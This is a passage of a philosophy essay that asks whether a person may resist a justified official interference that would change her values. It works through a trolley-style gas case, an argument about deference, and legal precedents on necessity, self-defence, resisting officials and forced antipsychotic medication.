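Everyone in the original case knows all the facts, but actual officials and the people they deal with don't. An official order, like the trip of McMahan's careful driver, can be permissible relative to the evidence but impermissible relative to the facts. Suppose faulty gauges show that gas is about to reach the five, who are actually safe. The order is permissible relative to the body's evidence, but it would destroy Mara's commitments without saving anyone.

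In that situation, relative to the facts, Mara may resist, and the engineer may even be liable to some defensive harm although he is following a lawful order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another of McMahan's cases, in which a man makes a phone call without knowing that a terrorist has rigged his phone to set off a bomb. McMahan thinks the caller, unlike the driver, is not liable, because he had no reason to suspect any danger. An engineer who carries out orders to change people's values, knowing that one in ten is mistaken, has had far more warning than the driver. But he may reasonably believe he has a duty to obey, which weakens the case for holding him liable.

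None of this covers what Mara should do if she can't check the gauges. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of the body's orders are justified, and that Mara, on her own, correctly judges 70% of the justified orders and 70% of the unjustified ones. She would judge 100 orders as follows.

| | She thinks it justified | She thinks it unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| 90 justified orders | 63 | 27 |
| 10 unjustified orders | 3 | 7 |

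She would call 34 orders unjustified and be correct about seven of them, or about 21%. So she would usually be wrong when she disagreed with the body, even though she is usually right overall. To be right in most of those disagreements, she would have to be more reliable than the body. This is a good argument for deference and supports Raz.

But the 90% is an average over all the body's orders, and Mara needs to know how reliable the body is in cases like hers. If it is right only 60% of the time about people whom its members dislike, her verdict that such an order is unjustified would be correct about 61% of the time. The body's record may also look better than it is, because officials usually learn of their mistakes from complaints, and people whose values they have wrongly changed may be happy and not complain. But if Mara would reject any order to change her, however well founded, her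 rejection is no evidence that the order is unjustified, and she would be right only as often as the body is wrong, which is 10% of the time.

The figures also don't account for some mistakes being easier to spot than others. Raz distinguishes a clear mistake from a large one. An error of thousands in a long sum may go unnoticed until someone adds it up again, while a small slip can be obvious at a glance. If Mara sees the five walking down the road, or finds somebody else's name on the order, she doesn't need to repeat the body's reasoning to know something has gone wrong, and the 70% no longer applies to her. If she merely thinks the body gave her commitments too little weight, the figure probably still applies.

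How bad each mistake would be also matters. On the table's figures, if she acts on her verdict, she will block 27 justified orders for every seven unjustified ones. That would reduce the expected harm only if wrongly losing her commitments were nearly four times as bad as wrongly blocking the gas. The permanence of the change doesn't entitle her to the benefit of the doubt when five lives depend on the gas, because wrongly blocking it is also permanent and much worse. People who think she may block even a justified order don't need the argument from error, and for everyone else it is weak here.

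It becomes much stronger if the five can wait. Suppose the gas will not reach them for a week, and a second panel could examine the order by tomorrow. Releasing the gas today would be irreversible and would gain nothing. If the panel is right 90% of the time and makes its mistakes independently, about 70% of the orders that both it and Mara reject would be unjustified. If it reads the same faulty gauges as the body, its agreement adds very little. Courts ruling on forced medication have similarly considered whether the reviewers were independent of the doctors treating the patient.

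Delay and review work best against errors of fact, such as a broken gauge or a mistaken identity. They do less against a prejudice that the reviewers share, and nothing for a person who accepts the findings but still thinks the authority has asked too much of her. Both must also come before the release, because a later review would be too late to save Mara's commitments, and by then she might never request one. Someone else, perhaps her husband, should therefore be able to appeal for her, and the review should happen even if nobody asks for it.

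If officials refuse a review that would endanger nobody, they have not shown that releasing the gas now is necessary, so their justification is incomplete. Mara may then be permitted to jam the valve for a day, even if she would have to submit to a properly reviewed order. She should jam it in a way she can undo, and keep the wrench at hand in case the five have less time than everyone thought.

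## What the law lets a person resist

Judges and legislators have had to decide what people may do when someone else has a good reason to interfere with them. The best-known cases involve docks, arrests and antipsychotic drugs. None matches Mara's case exactly, but together they cover most of her choices.

### Tying up at someone else's dock

In November 1904, Sylvester Ploof was sailing on Lake Champlain with his wife and two children when a violent storm hit. By his account, he tied his sloop to Henry Putnam's dock, and Putnam's servant untied it. The storm drove the sloop ashore and destroyed it, and the family were injured. Putnam argued that this story, even if true, gave Ploof no legal claim. The Supreme Court of Vermont disagreed and sent the case back to the lower court.

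Justice Munson (1908), in *Sylvester A. Ploof v. Henry W. Putnam*, held that necessity can justify going onto another person's land, especially to save lives. He cited an old case in which the court held that a barge passenger acted lawfully when he threw another passenger's casket overboard in a storm to save everyone. Ploof's case goes further because he was suing a dock owner for resisting his use of the dock. If Ploof had only a liberty to use the dock, Putnam could have untied the sloop without wronging him. The court treated Ploof as also having a claim that Putnam leave the ropes alone.

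A year later, the steamship Reynolds was unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a storm began. By the time the crew finished unloading, the wind was blowing at fifty miles an hour and no tug could tow the ship out. The crew kept it tied to the dock and replaced the ropes as they wore through. The waves threw the ship against the dock, causing $500 in damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co*, O'Brien (1910) agreed that the crew had acted prudently but made the ship's owner pay, because the crew had deliberately protected the ship in a way that damaged the dock. He thought the owner would have owed nothing if the storm had thrown a disabled ship against the dock. Justice Lewis dissented because he thought anyone who builds a dock and contracts to moor ships there takes the risk that a storm will trap one.

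O'Brien added that Ploof would have had to pay too, if his sloop had stayed and damaged the dock. So a dock owner must let the ship stay but may claim compensation for the damage. Section 904 of the German Civil Code, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's translation, contains both rules. An owner may not prohibit an interference with his property that is necessary to avert a present danger if the threatened damage is disproportionately great compared with the damage to him, but he may demand compensation. This supports McMahan's point that someone can owe compensation without being open to resistance.

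The German rule was a late addition. Kant had dismissed the right of necessity as an "alleged right", because need can't make a wrong lawful. *Tracing the Permission to Act in Necessity in the Germanic Tradition* (Messner-Kreuzbauer, 2024) recounts that the jurist Rudolf Merkel complained in 1895 that the first two drafts of the Code had overlooked the problem. He collected local rules that let travellers chop wood to mend a cart or cross a field when the road was blocked. His book persuaded the drafters to add a provision, but they never agreed on why it was right. Some thought the two people's rights collided, and others appealed to intuition or social responsibility. They also thought saving valuable property would have economic advantages.

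The reason for section 904 matters for Mara's case, because if the rule rests on the greater value of what the rescuer saves, it could extend to minds once enough lives are at stake. If it rests on the social limits of property instead, we have no reason from it to think that a person's commitments have similar limits.

Austrian reformers considered the German rule in 1916 and rejected it. They assumed that acts of necessity were always wrongful, but they allowed judges to reduce the compensation. A judge must consider, among other things, whether the injured person refrained from defending himself out of regard for the danger the other person faced. A legislature can therefore leave a victim free to resist and still reward him for not resisting. Austrian lawyers later came to accept that some acts of necessity are permissible.

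Even in Germany, the permission mostly covers property. According to Messner-Kreuzbauer's summary, someone who kills or severely injures an innocent bystander acts wrongly, even to save a life, and can at most have an excuse. If German judges treated the permanent loss of Mara's commitments like a severe injury, the engineer would have no legal justification. Mara, unlike Putnam, would then be facing an ordinary wrong rather than a justified interference.

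### Only against unlawful force

The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute drafted for states to adopt or adapt, lets a person use force on someone else when she believes it immediately necessary to protect herself against that person's unlawful force (section 3.04). Section 32 of the *German Criminal Code* similarly allows the defensive action necessary to avert a present unlawful attack on oneself or another. Under section 34 of the German code, an act that averts a danger is not unlawful if it is an adequate means of doing so and the interest it protects substantially outweighs the one it interferes with.

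Whether Mara may hit the engineer depends on whether the law justifies what he is doing, and legal systems can differ about that. The commentary to the Model Penal Code would justify even breaching a dike and flooding a farm, killing the people on it, if nothing else would save a town. By that standard the engineer is probably justified, in which case Mara may not use force against him. If a German court found that he had no justification, she could use any force necessary to stop him, and a stranger could help her.

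The definition of unlawful force also leaves some room for argument. New Jersey has adopted the definition in section 3.11 of the Code almost word for word. *2024 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2024) defines unlawful force as force used without consent that is a crime or an actionable tort, meaning a wrong for which the victim can sue. The force remains unlawful if the person using it has a defence, such as youth or mental incapacity, that does not amount to a privilege to use it. Hawaii's definition, in *HRS 0703*, mentions only crimes. In New Jersey, a lawyer could try to argue that if Mara can sue the engineer afterwards, his act is actionable and she may resist it. But his privilege probably covers the act, so that he would only owe compensation, as in Duluth.

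Both codes' self-defence rules deal with force against the person who interferes. If Mara runs, she uses no force and needs no such defence. If she lies or jams the valve, prosecutors would have to rely on other offences, perhaps including homicide, since the five would die. Under the Model Penal Code, she could not kill even an unlawful attacker to save her commitments, unless a court counted the damage as serious bodily harm. The Code otherwise permits deadly force only against threats of death, kidnapping or forced sexual intercourse.

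### Can two opponents both be justified?

The encyclopedia article *Justification* explains the theory behind the rule. A court asks first whether the accused broke a rule of criminal law, then whether he was justified, and finally, if he wasn't, whether he was personally responsible. A police officer who uses necessary force in a valid arrest breaks a rule but acts lawfully, so the person under arrest has no right of self-defence. An insane attacker isn't responsible, but his victim does have that right because the attack is still unlawful.

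George Fletcher, an American criminal law theorist, is the best-known defender of the principle that nobody can justifiably resist a justified act. He holds that a justification shows that an act is right, so others may help with it and nobody may stop it. An excuse shows only that we shouldn't blame this particular person. Frowe's argument that Workman may not stop Engineer relies on a similar thought.

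Douglas Husak challenged the principle in his 1999 article "Conflicts of Justifications". One can object that a legal justification often shows only that an act was acceptable, and other people need not stand aside for every acceptable act. Even according to the encyclopedia article, the law could change to allow self-defense against both justified and excused attacks, or against neither. If so, the ban on resisting justified force is a choice by lawmakers and doesn't follow from the meaning of "justified".

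Mistakes create another difficulty. Suppose the two travellers on the dark road attack each other, each honestly believing that the other is a murderer. Section 3.04 requires only a belief that defence is needed, so a jury could find that both used justifiable force. In *Mistake of Fact in the Objective Theory of Justification*, Christopher calls it an especially thorny problem whether reasonable mistakes of this kind justify the force or only excuse it. West German law treated the mistaken defender as at most excused, and the encyclopedia article presents this as the better solution. It keeps the theory consistent, but someone who did everything we could reasonably ask of her may dislike being told that she acted wrongly. It also doesn't help with McMahan's gladiators, because they know all the facts.

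German law can excuse both gladiators. Under section 35 of its Criminal Code, a person acts without guilt if she commits an unlawful act to avert a present danger to life, limb or liberty that she cannot avert in any other way. The danger may threaten her, a relative or someone close to her. She loses the excuse if she could be expected to accept the danger, for example because she caused it.

This excuse covers nearly the same people as the agent-relative permission philosophers have discussed. Workman could claim it for throwing the grenade, and so could his sister if she threw the grenade on his behalf, but a stranger could not. But the excuse gives none of them a right to act. An excused attack is still unlawful, so Engineer may defend herself if her own act is lawful. Mara may not have the excuse, because her commitments do not clearly concern life, limb or liberty. In variant (c) she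 would probably lose it anyway, since she caused the danger.

Hosein distinguishes between stopping a justified act and harming the person who does it, and Ferzan accepts this in her Jotwell review. The distinction is hard to fit into this scheme because lawyers who ask only whether the force was unlawful cannot easily say that Mara may not stop the engineer but may blow the gas back at him once the five are safe.

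### Resisting officials

In variant (b), the engineer acts on an official order. Under section 3.04, Mara may not use force against what she knows is a police arrest, even if the arrest is unlawful. German law gives her somewhat more freedom. Section 113 of the *German Criminal Code* punishes forcible resistance to officials who are enforcing the law, but not if the official act was unlawful. The penalty is up to three years in prison or a fine.

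A person who wrongly thinks the act unlawful may also escape punishment under that section, if she could not have avoided the mistake and could not reasonably have been expected to use legal remedies instead. If she could have been expected to use them, the court may still reduce her sentence or waive it. This is a sensible way to treat people who can't check whether an interference is justified, because it encourages them to go to court without requiring it when the harm would come before the hearing.

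### Drugs against a patient's will

The closest legal cases to an authorised change of mind are about antipsychotic drugs. Walter Harper, a prisoner in Washington State, took them voluntarily until 1982, when he refused. The prison's policy let a psychiatrist medicate him by force only if he had a mental disorder and was gravely disabled or likely to cause serious harm. He was entitled to a hearing before a psychiatrist, a psychologist and a prison official, none of whom was currently treating him. He could attend, present evidence, question staff and have a lay adviser. He could then appeal to the superintendent and to a court.

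In Washington v. Harper (1990), the US Supreme Court upheld this policy by six votes to three. The majority recognised that Harper had a significant liberty interest in avoiding the drugs, but held that the state could override it if he was dangerous and the treatment was in his medical interest. No judge had to approve the treatment beforehand. Justice Stevens, dissenting in part, thought that drugging someone to alter his will and mind takes away his liberty in the most literal sense, and that the prison's own staff were not independent enough to authorise it.

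David Riggins was awaiting trial in Nevada for murder and robbery. He had asked for help with voices in his head, and doctors were giving him a large daily dose of the antipsychotic Mellaril. He asked to stop taking it during the trial because he was pleading insanity and wanted the jury to see him unmedicated. The judge refused without explaining why, and the jury convicted Riggins and sentenced him to death. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in Riggins v. Nevada (1992) because the judge had made no findings that could justify forcing the medication on him. Nevada could have justified it by showing that the drug was medically appropriate and, considering milder alternatives, essential for his own or other people's safety. The state might also have justified it by showing that it couldn't try him by less intrusive means.

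Charles Sell, a dentist from Missouri, faced charges of fraud and later of attempted murder. He had a long history of delusions, and had once told doctors that communists had contaminated the gold he used for fillings. He was not fit to stand trial, and the government wanted to medicate him until he was. In Sell v. United States (2003), the Supreme Court set out four conditions for doing this to a defendant who isn't dangerous:

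1. Important government interests are at stake, such as trying a serious crime. Special facts can weaken them, for example if the defendant will spend years in an institution anyway.
2. The drugs will significantly further those interests. They must be substantially likely to make him fit for trial, and substantially unlikely to have side effects that seriously interfere with his defence.
3. The drugs are necessary, because less intrusive treatments are unlikely to work about as well.
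4. The drugs are medically appropriate, meaning that they are in his best medical interest.

The lower courts had not applied this test properly, so the Supreme Court set aside the order. It thought such orders might be rare.

The Court also let Sell appeal before his trial, although defendants must usually wait until afterwards. The majority reasoned that an acquittal could not undo medication he had already received. Justice Scalia objected that defendants could now disrupt trials by suddenly refusing their drugs and appealing. The majority's reason applies even more strongly to Mara, who may not want to complain afterwards.

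A patient in these cases could refuse the drugs, have someone hear his reasons and appeal. Once a valid order was in place, he had no right to fight the nurses, because their force was lawful. But Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in 2021 that doctors may not forcibly treat a detained patient for his own protection if he had refused the treatment in advance, while able to decide freely. The court did not give such a refusal the same effect where other people's safety was at stake. Mara's signed refusal would therefore carry less weight than if the gas were for her own protection, since it is for the sake of the five.

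### How far the drug cases reach

Treating psychosis doesn't clearly change a person's values. If a drug rid Sell of his belief about the gold, he could still care about his patients and might look after them better, because he could again respond to evidence. The gas removes Mara's values but leaves her reasoning as it was. The contrast is imperfect, because antipsychotics can dull people's feelings and motivation, and a delusion can be part of someone's religion. Still, Mara isn't ill, and the judges were weighing treatments for an illness.

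The main limit on using the cases against her is that Harper, Riggins and Sell all require the drugs to be medically appropriate, and the gas does her no medical good. A court that followed them would reject the order on that ground, without having to decide how many lives her commitments are worth. The body in variant (b) would need some other legal basis.

Compulsory vaccination looks more promising, because it burdens healthy people for the sake of others. In Jacobson v. Massachusetts (1905), the Supreme Court upheld a five-dollar fine for a man who had refused a smallpox vaccine. But nobody had vaccinated him by force, and the vaccine would not have changed his values. In Stanley v. Georgia (1969), the Court held that a state may not base a law on the desirability of controlling people's private thoughts. That holding would be a serious objection to the pill in variant (a), which works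 by making Mara want what the rescuer wants. It is a weaker objection to the gas, because the engineer doesn't care what she thinks.

Recent changes in the law have not filled this gap. Montana and Connecticut passed laws in 2025 that restrict what companies may do with neural data, but these cover reading information from people's nervous systems, not changing their minds. In November 2024, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the law could not require all forced treatment to take place in a hospital, and gave the legislature until the end of 2026 to amend it. That ruling, too, is about people whose illness prevents them from deciding about their own treatment.

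### Forbidden but not punished

A legal system can forbid resistance without punishing it. In Germany, a prisoner who climbs over the wall alone, without hurting anyone or breaking anything, commits no crime by escaping. Lawyers usually explain this as a concession to the natural desire for freedom. Section 120 of the Criminal Code does punish anyone who frees him or helps him escape, and section 121 punishes prisoners who band together to break out by force.

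German law does not make escape from prison a crime in itself, but a prisoner still has no right to leave. The police may bring him back, and if he fights them he is resisting a lawful act. He therefore has less freedom than Hobbes allowed the condemned man, who was at liberty to resist. German law is still more lenient than American federal law, which punishes escape itself with up to five years in prison.

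A legislature could treat people like Mara in the same way. It might forbid residents to avoid an authorised change and let officers stop them at the edge of town, but not punish anyone who got away. It could still punish her sister for driving the car. Extending this leniency to jamming the valve would be harder, because a prisoner who escapes doesn't usually cause anyone's death, and German law punishes the crimes he commits while escaping.

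### The law as evidence about morality

Ploof and section 904 come from different legal traditions and reach much the same result, which is some evidence that people find it fair. They also show that the law can give a person a claim to compensation without a right to resist, and can impose a duty to stay put without punishing her for breaking it. Anyone who calls these combinations incoherent has to explain how courts apply them.

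Legal rules are weaker evidence about what Mara may do, because lawmakers have to write one rule for everybody, including people who are wrong about the facts or would block a rescue to avoid a headache. If people could resist whenever they judged an official's reasons too weak, many arrests would turn into fights. That can justify a ban on resistance even if some people would otherwise be morally entitled to resist.

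Judges sometimes openly separate the moral question from the legal one. In McFall v. Shimp (1978), a man dying of a bone marrow disease asked a Pennsylvania court to order his cousin to donate marrow. The judge called the cousin's refusal morally indefensible but would not order the donation. Lawmakers can also forbid something morally permissible because allowing it would be too dangerous in general.

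Under the rule against resisting an unlawful arrest, a person must submit for now and take the matter to court, even though the officer may be wrong and she may have a valid complaint. This is usually reasonable, because she can get out of jail and sue. That reason for submitting largely disappears when an interference with her mind would change whether she wants to sue at all.
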